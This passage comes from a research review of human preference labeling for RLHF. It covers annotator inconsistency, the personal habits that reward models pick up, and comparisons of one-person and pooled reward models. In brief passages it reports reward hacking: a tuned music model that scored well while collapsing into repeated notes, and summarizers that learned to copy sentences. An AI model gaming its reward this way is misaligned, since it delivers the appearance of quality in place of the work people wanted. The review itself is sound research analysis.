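The paper reports that 57% of inconsistent responses were non-attitudes. This figure comes from 44 PRISM cases in which the same person scored identical replies from the same model at least 15 points apart. The researchers classified 25 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as genuine. Because they selected all 44 for being inconsistent, the 57% doesn't measure how common non-attitudes are among preference labels overall. The 25 cases make up less than 4% of the 683 pairs they started with.

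The classification also depends on judgments about content. Ghafouri and colleagues reasoned that nobody could hold a real preference about a routine greeting, so they classified all 18 inconsistencies on generic exchanges as non-attitudes. But someone who used the scale differently from one day to the next could produce the same scores. Choosing between two concrete responses avoids that problem, and the researchers accept that it can be more direct than reporting an abstract preference. Their evidence therefore applies only indirectly to preference pairs.

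They also argue that inconsistency biases a group's verdicts. For each person in PluriHarms, they measured how much ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy, relative to random sets of that person's ratings. People with below-median variation rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than people above the median. According to the paper, filtering out highly inconsistent annotators flips the majority's harm verdict on 18.6% of prompts. In the appendix, which simulates panels of five annotators, the verdict flips on 17 prompts. That is 11.3% of all 150, so the 18.6% must come from a smaller set of prompts or a different count.

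A bigger problem is that this measure doesn't use repeated questions, so someone who carefully separates mild from severe requests about self-harm would count as inconsistent within that theme. Filtering such people out could remove good judgment along with noise.

One objection to Ghafouri and colleagues' position is that a richer statistical model, with separate settings for each annotator and item, could account for the noise. They reply that a non-attitude needs different treatment from a judgment that depends on wording, because only the latter contains information about values. Another objection is that errors average out in large datasets, but they reply that systematic errors don't. With a single annotator, random errors still average out over many pairs, but no one else's labels offset that person's systematic errors.

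Careless annotators might also explain the results. The researchers answer that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, and that they vary with wording and content. They are more open to two other objections, that human feedback may matter less as developers find other training signals, and that the problem may be too rare in practice to affect finished models. They accept that larger studies are needed to establish how common the problem is and what effects it has.

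The last objection is that repeating items adds to the cost of annotation. Training on a single annotator has an advantage here, because one person labels more items and the same share of repeats gives a more precise estimate of their consistency. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator. If a person's true repeat agreement were 68%, 20 repeats would measure it only to within about 20 percentage points. Someone who made 6,500 comparisons, the estimated average for Anthropic's busiest crowdworkers, would repeat 325 at the 5% rate, enough to measure it to within about five points.

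An annotator could score well on such a test even if the labels don't mean what the developer thinks. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative." That person could pass every repeat test while answering a different question from the one the developer intended.

### Do cleaner labels train better models?

Random labeling errors mostly slow learning. If a fifth of an annotator's labels flip at random, a response that would have won 60% of its comparisons wins 56%. It still wins more often than it loses, but a developer needs nearly three times as many comparisons to detect the smaller lead. Cleaner labels should therefore help, unless the developer gets them by discarding the informative pairs.

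Gooding and Mansoor tested this with summaries that several people had compared. They built four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each: one with the highest agreement between annotators, one with the lowest, one with a balanced range, and one drawn at random. A reward model trained on the balanced range predicted held-out choices most accurately, and the low-agreement one did clearly worst. The researchers then checked how closely each reward model's scores followed expert ratings of other summaries, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship:

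| Agreement in the training set | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Balanced range | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

Gooding and Mansoor suggest that people agree most when one summary is obviously better, so high-agreement pairs may teach a reward model only superficial signs of quality. The results for coherence and relevance fit this explanation, but those for factual consistency don't. The random sample also scored 0.69 on factual consistency and the balanced set 0.35, though the two had nearly the same spread of agreement. A gap that size between such similar sets suggests that chance played a large part. The poor results from low-agreement pairs are easier to trust because they appear on every measure.

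In Meta's experiment on chat replies, a reward model trained on one randomly chosen label per pair did as well as one trained only on unanimous pairs. Nie and colleagues found that cleaner labels mattered much more for testing. Training on single labels raised accuracy by about four percentage points when they tested the models against unanimous judgments, but appeared to raise it only from 59.0% to 60.2% when they tested against single labels. A developer who used only the second test might have concluded that the training had barely worked. Nie and colleagues caution that tasks requiring factual precision may still need stricter agreement during training.

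Both experiments measured agreement between people, which is a poor guide to how consistent any one person is. The kidney comparison that split participants almost evenly would look noisy in a pooled dataset, even though most individuals answered it consistently. Filtering by crowd agreement would remove many of the comparisons that distinguish one person from another. For a single annotator, the relevant filter is how often that person gives the same answer when asked again, but none of these experiments tested whether filtering this way produces a better reward model.

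A developer could have the annotator judge every pair three times and keep the majority answer. If each answer independently had a 20% chance of differing from the annotator's usual choice, the majority would match that choice about 90% of the time. On pairs where the annotator was choosing at random, the majority answer would still be random. To reduce the labeling, the developer could instead collect single labels on many different pairs for training and use repeated labels only for the test set.

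### One expert as the final judge

Some teams avoid conflicting labels by giving one expert the final say on every case. The dataset then contains no disagreement because it records only one opinion per case. The expert may still be inconsistent, and another expert might have decided differently.

The choice of expert matters more in some subjects than in others. Among the 16 experts in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, agreement was 0.50 for law and regulation but 0.35 for the arts, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Replacing one expert with another would therefore tend to change more labels in the arts than in law.

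Whether one judge is enough also depends on what the labels are for. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes prescriptive annotation, which asks people to apply a rule, from descriptive annotation, which asks for their own opinions. One well-trained expert may be enough for prescriptive annotation, where disagreement is a mistake or a sign that the rule is unclear. In descriptive annotation, disagreement is part of the result, and one expert's labels describe only that expert's opinions.

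Detailed guidelines would probably raise an annotator's repeat agreement, but the labels would then be weaker evidence of the annotator's own values. An expert who always penalized unsupported medical claims because an employer's rubric required it could score close to 100% on a repeat test whether or not they cared about such claims.

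## Which personal habits does the model pick up?

A person's habits push their labels in the same direction every time, so collecting more of their labels doesn't average out the habits as it would random mistakes. If an annotator always favors bulleted answers, a reward model trained on their choices will learn to score bullet points highly.

### Why pooling weakens personal habits

A simple equation shows what happens to such a habit in a pool. Suppose annotator i scores a response y as

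rᵢ(y) = q(y) + wᵢ·f(y).

Here q(y) is the quality that every annotator sees in the response. The feature f(y) is 1 if the response has bullet points and 0 if it doesn't, and the weight wᵢ is how much annotator i likes bullet points. Suppose these weights average 0 across people, with a standard deviation of 1. If n people with unrelated tastes label equal amounts of data, their average weight has a standard deviation of 1/√n, or 0.1 for 100 annotators, because some people's liking offsets other people's dislike. With a single annotator, nothing offsets the weight, so the standard deviation stays at 1.

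Real pools cancel habits less well than this, because a few people often do most of the annotation and annotators from similar backgrounds may share tastes. The last column below shows how often a pool whose average weight is one standard deviation above zero would pick the bulleted answer when two answers are equally good.

| Who labels | Standard deviation of the average weight | Bulleted answer picked |
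|---|---|---|
| One annotator | 1.00 | 73% |
| 100 equal annotators, with a correlation of 0.2 between any two people's weights | 0.46 | 61% |
| 20 busy annotators with 4% of the labels each, plus many occasional ones | 0.18 | 54% |
| 100 equal annotators with unrelated tastes | 0.10 | 52% |

Pooling many people's choices does not remove a taste that everyone shares. If every annotator's weight on a trait were 0.5 higher, the average would also be 0.5 higher, no matter how many people labeled. The best-known candidate for a shared taste is a preference for longer responses. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) tested possible biases on about 13,000 human choices from three datasets, using a language model to judge which response showed each trait. In Chatbot Arena, where visitors to a website compare chatbots, and in PRISM, people chose the response that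 was "overly lengthy" 57% to 58% of the time. They chose the one with a numbered list 62% of the time in Chatbot Arena and 72% in PRISM. A model trained on just one typical member of either pool would probably pick up the same preferences.

The equation is only a linear approximation. Pooling averages people's choice probabilities rather than their scores, so a pooled reward model slightly underestimates even a shared taste. If people's weights vary around a mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 1, the model would learn a weight of about 0.83. Tastes also depend on the request. The same person might want bullet points in a recipe but dislike them in a letter of condolence, and no single weight describes both preferences.

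### How much disagreement is about style?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for the reasons why annotators disagree. They used MultiPref and a second dataset, HelpSteer2, in which three to five people scored each response. Annotators disagreed about which response was better on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving out pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. The researchers then read samples of these disagreements and sorted them by cause. One pair could have several causes, and these were among the most common:

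| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Length ranks first in both datasets, even though annotators as a group tend to prefer longer answers. The researchers concluded that more than 75% of disagreements involved factors such as length, technical level or an ambiguous request, and that most disagreements reflected individual taste rather than mistakes.

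These causes are the researchers' interpretations of the pairs. When three of them sorted the same examples independently, their agreement was just under 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When people disagreed over length, some of them might also have chosen differently the next day.

Zhang and colleagues trained some reward models on annotators' majority votes and others on every individual label. When annotators disagreed about a pair of responses, both kinds of model still scored one response above the other by about as much as when annotators agreed. A model trained on pooled preferences can therefore have a definite style that reflects the majority's tastes.

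A consistent pattern in one person's labels can also come from something other than taste. The possibilities look like this for the question of whether to lend a friend $2,000:

| Origin of the pattern | Example | What a reward model could learn |
|---|---|---|
| A value | Prefers frankness about the risk | Frank answers score higher |
| A taste in style | Prefers three sentences to a page | Short answers score higher |
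| An interpretation of the task | Takes "better" to mean "safer to follow" | Cautious advice scores higher, even where the person wouldn't want it |
| An artifact of the procedure | Usually picks the response on the left | Whatever the responses on the left have in common |

Whether a model picks up the value itself, or only the wording that usually comes with it, is a separate question.

Position bias is fairly easy to deal with, because a reward model isn't given each response's position on the screen. If a program shuffles the order, the bias only adds noise. But if the developer always shows one model's answers on the left, the reward model could learn to score that model's style higher.

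Fatigue is harder to remove. A tired annotator may stop reading closely and judge by obvious features such as length or formatting. Fatigue may also explain why some participants in the kidney experiments came to rely on fewer attributes. If something similar happens with chatbot responses, long sessions would exaggerate the annotator's tastes in style, and shuffling the order wouldn't help.

### Can a model learn one annotator's habits?

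*Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019) was an early warning that a model can pick up personal habits. Its model often recognized the crowdworkers who had written the most examples for a dataset. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored between 0.76 and 0.91 for the top five writers in CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions. In OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, it scored 0.80 for one person who had written 24% of the examples. It did much worse on MNLI, a collection of about 400,000 sentence pairs from 380 people, where its scores were below 0.5.

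Telling a model who wrote each example raised its accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI. A gain of 1.7 percentage points on CommonsenseQA could have been due to chance.

The researchers also tested models on OpenBookQA questions from people whose work was missing from the training data. In all five tests, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random selection of questions. Some people may write harder questions, so the researchers ran a further check with the most productive writers. They moved 10% to 30% of one writer's test questions into the training set and removed other questions to keep its size the same. Accuracy on that writer's remaining questions quickly rose by 10 to 20 points for OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, but changed little for MNLI. Question difficulty alone would not explain the rise, so the models had probably been missing the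 writer's habits.

Those crowdworkers wrote examples, whereas *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studied people who judge them. The study used two datasets, each with four annotators who explained every judgment in writing. In VariErr, the annotators decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In R2, they rated how close two questions are in meaning, from −5 to 5.

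The researchers first checked whether habits were visible in the annotators' own work. They converted each label and explanation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. These embeddings mostly reflected the topic of the sentences being judged. To reduce that effect, they computed an embedding of the sentences alone and subtracted the part of each explanation's embedding that pointed in the same direction. They then averaged the results over several items from the same annotator and trained a simple classifier to identify the annotator.

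On new VariErr items, the classifier identified the annotator from a single explanation 57% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. With groups of 50 explanations, it was right 96% of the time. On R2, it was right 88% of the time with one explanation and always right with groups of ten. Grouping helps because one person's habits repeat while the topics change, so averaging over many items brings out the habits that averaging over many people would remove.

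Some of these habits were stylistic. One VariErr annotator wrote unusually long explanations, and another often used words such as "could" and "maybe." But the researchers also tested the classifier after removing everything in the embeddings that a linear formula could predict from a list of such markers. It still recognized 98% of VariErr groups, this time with 20 explanations in each.

Other habits came from how annotators interpreted the task. One R2 annotator mainly considered whether two questions were on the same topic, while another considered whether they would have the same answer. Such differences can change the labels a great deal. One R2 annotator gave low scores to 59% of the pairs, and another gave high scores to 79%.

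Chen and colleagues then tried to teach these habits to small language models. The simplest method was to prompt the model with 50 of an annotator's past answers and a written profile of their style. The alternative was to fine-tune a separate adapter for each annotator on roughly 250 to 300 of that person's answers. An adapter is a small set of extra parameters that changes a model's behavior while the original parameters stay fixed.

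A final stage used contrastive training, in which a model learns from the difference between two examples. For a given item, the chosen response was the target annotator's label and explanation, and the rejected response was another annotator's, which was also valid. The researchers applied DPO to these pairs, with the fine-tuned adapter as the frozen starting point. In VariErr, both responses also had to carry the same label, so the model could improve only by learning how the target annotator explains things. In the earlier equation, subtracting one person's score from another's removes the shared quality q(y) and leaves the difference between their weights.

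The results below are for Qwen3-4B. "Confidence" is the average probability a classifier assigned to the correct annotator when given a group of the model's outputs.

| Method | VariErr: same label as annotator | VariErr: confidence | R2: same score as annotator | R2: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No information about the annotator | 47.2% | 23.9% | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| Prompt with examples and profile | 54.5% | 49.4% | 41.5% | 94.7% |
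| Fine-tuned adapter | 63.8% | 84.5% | 45.0% | 92.9% |
| Adapter with contrastive training | 62.7% | 86.7% | 45.5% | 96.4% |

Prompting was clearly weaker than fine-tuning on VariErr, but it made the annotator about as recognizable on R2. Its weakness depended partly on model size. A prompted model with 235 billion parameters matched the VariErr labels 65.5% of the time, slightly more often than the small fine-tuned models, though confidence in the annotator's identity reached only 54.2%.

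The gains from contrastive training were small. Two human raters compared the methods on 50 VariErr items, judging whether each explanation was plausible for the annotator it imitated. One rater accepted 45.5% of the explanations from contrastive training, 43.5% from plain fine-tuning and 27% from prompting. The other accepted 46%, 45.5% and 45%.

Contrastive training can also exaggerate a person's habits. When Chen and colleagues stopped requiring both responses to have the same label, one model's imitations became slightly easier to recognize than the annotators' own work.

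Recording who gave each label may not be enough to separate people's habits. The researchers also trained one shared adapter on everyone's answers and specified which annotator it should imitate. On VariErr, confidence in the correct annotator was 31.2% for the shared adapter and 84.5% for separate adapters. The shared adapter reached 80.0% on R2, where the annotators differed more obviously.

Choices between chatbot responses, which none of these experiments tested, can also identify a person if there are enough of them. Suppose one annotator has a weight of 1 on bullet points and another a weight of 0, and both judge pairs of equally good answers that differ only in bullet points. The best guess about which annotator made a single choice would be right about 62% of the time, rising to about 96% with 50 choices from the same annotator. Real responses differ in many ways at once, so a model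 would need more choices to learn the same habit.

### Finding the habits in the labels

A developer with only one person's labels can't tell that person's constant habits from quality. Suppose the reward model gives bulleted answers an extra point. The annotator may simply like bullets, or bullets may make those answers clearer, in which case the extra point belongs in q(y). The predictions are the same whichever term of the equation includes the extra point, so more labels from the same person won't show which explanation is right.

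If a second annotator gives bullet points no credit, the developer learns that the two people differ, but not which of them is right. Even with a large pool of annotators, the developer can't separate quality from a bias that everyone shares. To do that, the developer needs other evidence, such as a test of whether readers understand the bulleted answers better.

The developer can at least find out which patterns the labels contain. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, do this in three steps:

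1. They compute an embedding of each response and subtract one from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that describes data with a few active features at a time, learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features. On average, only four are active for any pair.
2. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the difference in words, such as "uses emojis." Another model uses that description to mark 300 new pairs, and the researchers drop the feature if the marks don't match it.
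3. A regression estimates how much each remaining feature changes a response's chance of winning, holding length constant.

Across seven datasets, these features captured about two-thirds of a trained reward model's advantage over guessing. They also matched annotators' stated reasons fairly well. Where annotators had explained their choices, 60% of the explanations mentioned at least one of the pair's active features, as judged by a language model, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive ones.

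Only the third step uses the labels. The earlier steps show which preferences a dataset could reveal, since an annotator can't show a preference for prose if both responses are always lists. PRISM and another dataset, Community Alignment, gave annotators the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 different models and differed mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment asked one model for several answers with diverse values, so its responses differed more in content. The same person could therefore reveal different habits in each dataset.

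Community Alignment, the dataset from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, records who made each choice, so Movva and colleagues could estimate how much the weight on each feature varies between people. The bullet-point example set this variation to 1. Movva and colleagues' features are on a different scale, so the sizes of their weights can't be compared with that example. The last column gives their estimate for prose. For the other features, it gives the share that follows if the weights form a bell curve, as their model assumes.

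| Feature of the response | Average weight | Standard deviation between people | People with the opposite taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose instead of a list | −0.37 | 0.42 | 18% |
| Direct, practical suggestions | 0.39 | 0.22 | about 4% |
| Emphasis on environmental sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 | about 10% |
| Cultural or spiritual reflection instead of practical detail | −0.26 | 0.21 | about 11% |

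The preference for prose or lists depended on the individual annotator far more than any other feature did. A pool of 100 typical annotators would almost certainly teach a model to prefer lists, because their average weight on this feature would have a standard deviation of only about 0.04. But nearly one annotator in five, working alone, would push the model toward prose. Almost anyone would teach it to prefer direct, practical suggestions.

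This ranking leaves out personal tastes in length, because the analysis treats length as a control. The weight on prose varied with age, education and gender, and the weight on sustainability varied with politics and country. These tastes would therefore cancel out less completely in a pool of people with similar backgrounds.

Knowing whether a person prefers prose or lists only slightly improves predictions of their choices. Movva and colleagues started with a model of other people's preferences and adjusted only its weight on prose versus lists for each annotator, using up to 16 of that annotator's conversations. This improved predictions on the annotator's other conversations by at most 1.1% on a standard measure of accuracy. The choices were predictable mostly because of preferences that many annotators shared or features that the researchers had not personalized.

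The same method gives direct evidence that a reward model can pick up a pattern in its labels, though here the pattern came from a crowd. Users of Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, tended to vote against refusals even when the other response was toxic. A reward model trained on their votes chose the right answer only 8.9% of the time on a safety test where guessing would score 25%. The researchers then reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs that showed this pattern most strongly and retrained the model. Its safety score rose to 46.2%, while its other scores stayed within the margin of error. A developer could correct an unwanted habit in one annotator's labels the same way.

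The developer has to work out what a pattern means before correcting it. In Community Alignment, emphasizing sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 percentage points. The annotators were probably penalizing irrelevance rather than environmental concern, since 75% of them described themselves as politically center or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues also read the examples and found that sustainability usually had little to do with the request. One user wanted ideas for a formal outfit and got advice about renting clothes to protect the environment. A reward model could still apply the same penalty to questions where sustainability matters.

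Findeis and colleagues summarize the patterns in a short list of rules, which they call a constitution. A language model sees one labeled pair at a time and proposes rules that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output." A program groups similar rules and keeps one from each group. The language model then applies each remaining rule to all the pairs, and the researchers keep the rules that best reproduce the human labels. As a test, they created 30 pairs from three arbitrary preferences, such as cats over dogs. A language model following the resulting constitutions reproduced about 87% of the labels.

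They also chose two Chatbot Arena users with different preferences and wrote a three-principle personal constitution for each. Each constitution helped a language model reproduce its own user's choices but did not work well for the other user. One user had supplied only 9 labels and the other 12, and the researchers tested the constitutions on the same labels they had used to write them. With so few labels, some rules will fit by luck. A rule unrelated to a person's taste would match at least seven of nine choices 9% of the time, so among 50 such rules, four or five would look convincing.

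The two methods tend to find different things. In a comparison by Movva and colleagues, 43 of the 50 leading features from their own method helped predict people's choices, compared with 28 of 50 principles from *Inverse Constitutional AI*. The principles were usually broader and missed some specific patterns, including the votes against refusals.

Both teams warn that a rule can predict someone's choices without being the reason for them. Findeis and colleagues add that several constitutions may fit the same labels equally well. For example, "be concise," "don't repeat yourself" and "answer only what was asked" could all fit the choices of an annotator who usually picks the shorter response. To choose between these rules, the developer could ask the same annotator to judge new pairs for which the rules lead to different choices, such as a long answer with no repetition and a short one that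 repeats itself.

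## How do one-person models compare with crowd-trained ones?

The most direct test would be to train one model on a single person's labels and another on the same number of labels from a crowd, then have that person choose between the two models' answers without knowing which was which. No one appears to have published such an experiment. Some people have trained a model entirely on their own ratings, but did not compare it with a crowd-trained one. Other researchers have compared individual and pooled reward models, though mostly with programs that simulate users.

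### A backflip from 900 comparisons

One of the first successes of RLHF used ratings from the researchers themselves. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, which are easy to recognize but hard to specify in code. The rater watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. A reward model trained on these choices guided the robot's practice, and the rater then judged clips of its new behavior. After 900 comparisons and less than an hour of rating, the robot could flip, land upright and repeat.

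The paper says only that the feedback came from "the authors," but OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a single human evaluator. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, which produced a less elegant backflip than the one trained from feedback.

One person can therefore supply enough labels to teach a well-defined skill. But the backflip result is weak evidence about personal preferences, because almost anyone would have picked the same clips, so nine hundred labels from a crowd would probably have taught the robot much the same thing.

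The number of labels needed also depends on the design of the reward model. In *Preference Transformer* (2023), the same kind of robot learned from 300 human comparisons to flip twice in each jump. The reward model had to use the whole sequence of movements, because a model that scored each moment separately could not count rotations. A robot trained with that kind of model failed to learn the double flip.

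Christiano and colleagues used several contractors for other tasks, including seven Atari games. They compared the contractors' labels with those of a program that always preferred the clip with the higher game score and so was perfectly consistent. On most games, the contractors' labels worked about as well as the same number of labels from the program or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer labels from the program. The researchers suggest that the gap may be due to mistakes by the contractors, inconsistency between contractors working on the same training run, and an uneven pace of labeling. Using one annotator would remove only the inconsistency between people, and the experiment doesn't show how much that would narrow the gap.

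Perfectly consistent labels aren't always the best for training. In the racing game Enduro, contractors' labels worked better than a program's because the contractors rewarded any progress toward passing another car, even before it earned points.

### Forty hours of folk tunes

A much longer one-person project failed. Between November 2019 and January 2020, the independent researcher Gwern Branwen tried to improve a music model, a small version of OpenAI's early language model GPT-2 that wrote Irish folk tunes in a text-based musical notation. *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* describes about 23 rounds. In each, Branwen listened to pairs of generated tunes and picked the better one from each pair, then retrained the reward model and used it to tune the music model.

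Each pair took about 20 seconds, and Branwen could rate about 200 in an hour before needing a break. He rated 7,429 pairs in total, which took more than 40 hours. The count is somewhat too high because he recorded each tie as two ratings, with each tune winning once.

Branwen then compared tunes from the tuned and original models without knowing which model had produced each one. He preferred the tuned model in 93 of 210 comparisons (44%, although the write-up gives 46%). If tuning had made no difference, a result at least this far from an even split would happen about 11% of the time. The true win rate is plausibly between 38% and 51%, so a large improvement is unlikely.

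Branwen both supplied the labels and judged the tunes, so even a model that had learned only his personal taste should have won. But the two sets of tunes also used different settings for how randomly the model picks each note, which may have affected the result.

Branwen's main explanation is that he had too few ratings. In the 2019 project whose code he adapted, OpenAI needed 60,000 human labels to teach GPT-2 to summarize, but only 5,000 for simpler tasks such as continuing text in a particular style. Branwen's 7,429 ratings might therefore be plenty or far too few, depending on how hard musical taste is to learn. More labels don't guarantee a good result. OpenAI's summarization models learned to copy whole sentences because the labelers preferred summaries that did so.

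He also suspects that his pairs were uninformative. The two tunes in each pair were completely different, so there could have been many reasons for choosing one over the other. OpenAI had often compared two continuations of the same opening, which makes the reason for a choice easier to identify.

The automatic labels may also have been a problem. To save time, Branwen had a script mark a tune as the loser if it wouldn't play or contained a known pattern of endless repetition. The script produced about 71% of the 25,508 labels in the final dataset, and Branwen worries that the reward model learned to spot broken notation and little about music. The published script also seems to contain a mistake. Branwen meant it to record a tie when both tunes were broken, but it checks the first tune alone before checking both, so it would have declared the second tune the winner.

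Branwen adds that he never searched systematically for good training settings. The tuned model's output also kept collapsing into repeated notes, a sign that the model had learned to score well without writing good music.

None of this shows that using a single annotator caused the failure, since the same code, settings and automatic labels might have produced equally poor music with a crowd's ratings. Branwen thinks crowdsourcing might have helped because it would have supplied more labels, not because he wanted other people's opinions. He never rated the same pair twice, so we can't tell how consistent his choices were.

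### When one person's labels should win

A crowd can supply more labels, but one person's labels all reflect the preferences that the model needs to learn. To see how these advantages trade off, suppose a reward model has to learn 100 weights like the earlier one on bullet points, and the responses in each pair differ on all 100 traits, with each difference unrelated to the others.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a choice between two closely matched responses gives 1/4 of a unit of statistical information about each weight. After n choices by one person, the squared error in each weight averages about 4/n, so the total for all 100 weights is about 400/n. A model trained on unlimited crowd labels would have no random error, but it would learn the average person's weights. If this person differs from the average by 0.5 on five of the weights, the crowd model's total squared error is 5 × 0.5²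 = 1.25.

The one-person model does better once 400/n falls below 1.25, which takes just over 320 labels. If the person differs from the average by only 0.1 on those five weights, the crowd model's error is 0.05, and the one-person model needs more than 8,000 labels to do better. A person with unusual tastes could benefit from a one-person model after two hours of rating at Branwen's pace, while a more typical person would need over 40 hours.

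*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) proves a more general version of this trade-off for annotators sorted into groups, with one model per group. Using more groups fits each person's preferences better but increases random errors. The number of groups can range from one, which is pooled training, to one per person, which gives individual reward models.

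The paper also gives a reason crowd labels might be less honest. Suppose annotators report how strongly they favor each of two answers, and the system takes the lowest figure anyone gives each answer, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. One annotator favors answer A by 60% to 40%, and everyone else favors B by 80% to 20%. The lowest figures are 20% for A and 40% for B, so A ends up with a third of the total. If the first annotator claims to favor A by 87% to 13%, A ends up with about 60%, the share that annotator wanted. Most preference training doesn't combine opinions this way, but people who expect to be outvoted may still be tempted to exaggerate, and a sole annotator doesn't have that incentive.

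### A controlled comparison

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested eight methods on three datasets. In one of them, TL;DR, people had compared summaries of Reddit posts, and Dong and colleagues used labels from the five annotators who had contributed the most. The other two datasets had simulated users.

| Dataset | Who made the choices | Pairs with any disagreement | How often each annotator agreed with the majority |
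|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | Six simulated users with opposing preferences about expertise, amount of information and style | 100% | 51–59% |
| PersonalLLM | Eight existing reward models, each acting as a user | 87% | 33–93% |
| TL;DR | Five people | 49% | 81–87% |

The eight methods included an existing reward model with no further training, a pooled reward model, and individual reward models. Four others shared data between users while trying to learn how they differed. The last method put a few of the user's past choices in a language model's prompt, and it did no better than guessing. This is how often the main methods predicted users' choices with the largest training sets:

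| Method | P-SOUPS | PersonalLLM | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model | 51% | 62% | 65% |
| Pooled | 49% | 74% | 64% |
| Individual | 80% | 86% | 62% |
| Best method that shares data | 86% | 88% | 68% |

Individual reward models came second on both simulated datasets. On P-SOUPS, they beat the pooled model by 31 percentage points and lost to the best method that shared data by six. On PersonalLLM, they beat the pooled model by 12 points and lost to the best data-sharing method by two. But on TL;DR, the only dataset with real people, they did slightly worse than both the pooled model and the existing one, though Dong and colleagues regard nearly all the methods as comparable there.

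The P-SOUPS result is mostly due to how its creators designed the users. For every user who prefers an expert answer, another prefers a simple one, so their choices cancel out when pooled. The pooled model stayed at about 50% whether it had 1,000 or 50,000 training samples. With 1,000 samples, individual models reached 74%, while the method that eventually did best reached only 55%. Sharing data helped only once there was enough data to tell the users apart.

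Simulated users also never change their minds, unlike real people. Dong and colleagues couldn't measure how consistent the TL;DR annotators were because they had no repeated questions.

The paper attributes the tie on TL;DR to a lack of "room for personalization", the gap between how well a pooled model predicts a person's choices and how consistent those choices are. An individual model has little to add if people mostly agree with each other or are too inconsistent for any model to predict.

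Agreement between annotators can't fully explain the result, though. Each TL;DR annotator agreed with the majority at least 81% of the time. That figure is somewhat inflated because each person's own vote counts toward the majority, but a pooled model that predicted the majority perfectly would still have done far better than 64%. The models missed much of what these five people had in common, and errors that large would make a real difference between individual and pooled training hard to detect.

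### The user whom pooling fails

Averages can hide poor predictions for someone with unusual preferences. Dong and colleagues also reported the results for each PersonalLLM user, and the pooled model predicted one user's choices correctly only 35% of the time, which is worse than random guessing. An individual model was right 71% of the time for this user.

Sharing data helped this user less reliably. The sharing method with the best average accuracy predicted 57% of this user's choices. Another predicted 81%, but only 46% for a different user whose choices the pooled model had predicted well.

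That one user accounted for over half of the total gain from individual training in this comparison. For two of the other seven, the pooled model was slightly more accurate than the individual one. Individual training helps a few users a lot and makes predictions slightly less accurate for some, but a developer who looked only at the average might conclude that everyone benefits moderately.

This user is a reward model that disagreed with most of the other seven, so its result doesn't show how often pooling fails a real person this badly. None of the five TL;DR annotators disagreed with the majority nearly as often, but they were all prolific workers on the same project and may have been more alike than people in general.

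### What happens to safety and reasoning?

A reward model that learns one person's preferences could get worse at recognizing a safe or correct answer. To test this, Dong and colleagues further trained an existing reward model on each dataset and tested the results on RewardBench, a collection of response pairs in which one response is known to be better. The original model chose the better response on 92% of the safety pairs and 84% of the reasoning pairs.

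| Further training on | Safety, pooled | Safety, individual | Reasoning, pooled | Reasoning, individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 70% | 82% | 58% | 77% |
| PersonalLLM | 83% | 88% | 75% | 83% |
| TL;DR | 87% | 93% | 83% | 84% |

Dong and colleagues call these losses a "personalization tax" and report declines of up to 20% on safety and reasoning. But their detailed results don't support blaming personalization, because the pooled model did worse than the individual models on every dataset. On P-SOUPS, individual training lowered the safety score by 10 points and the reasoning score by 7, while pooled training lowered them by 22 and 26. The individual models' largest loss was 20 points, on ordinary chat.

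Contradictory labels may have caused the extra damage. Training on them keeps changing the model without giving it anything consistent to learn, so it could lose abilities it already had. That would explain why the losses were greatest on P-SOUPS, where users always disagreed, but Dong and colleagues didn't test this.

Training on one real person's labels left the safety and reasoning scores essentially unchanged, but it didn't improve predictions of that person's choices either. Annotators choosing between Reddit summaries also have few chances to reward unsafe advice. Training on labels from someone who preferred reckless medical or legal answers could produce a worse model. The table would not show this, because each figure for individual training summarizes several users' models.

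All these figures describe reward models choosing between finished responses. Dong and colleagues didn't use the reward models to tune a chatbot, so the effect on a chatbot's behavior could be larger or smaller.

### Newer studies with real annotators

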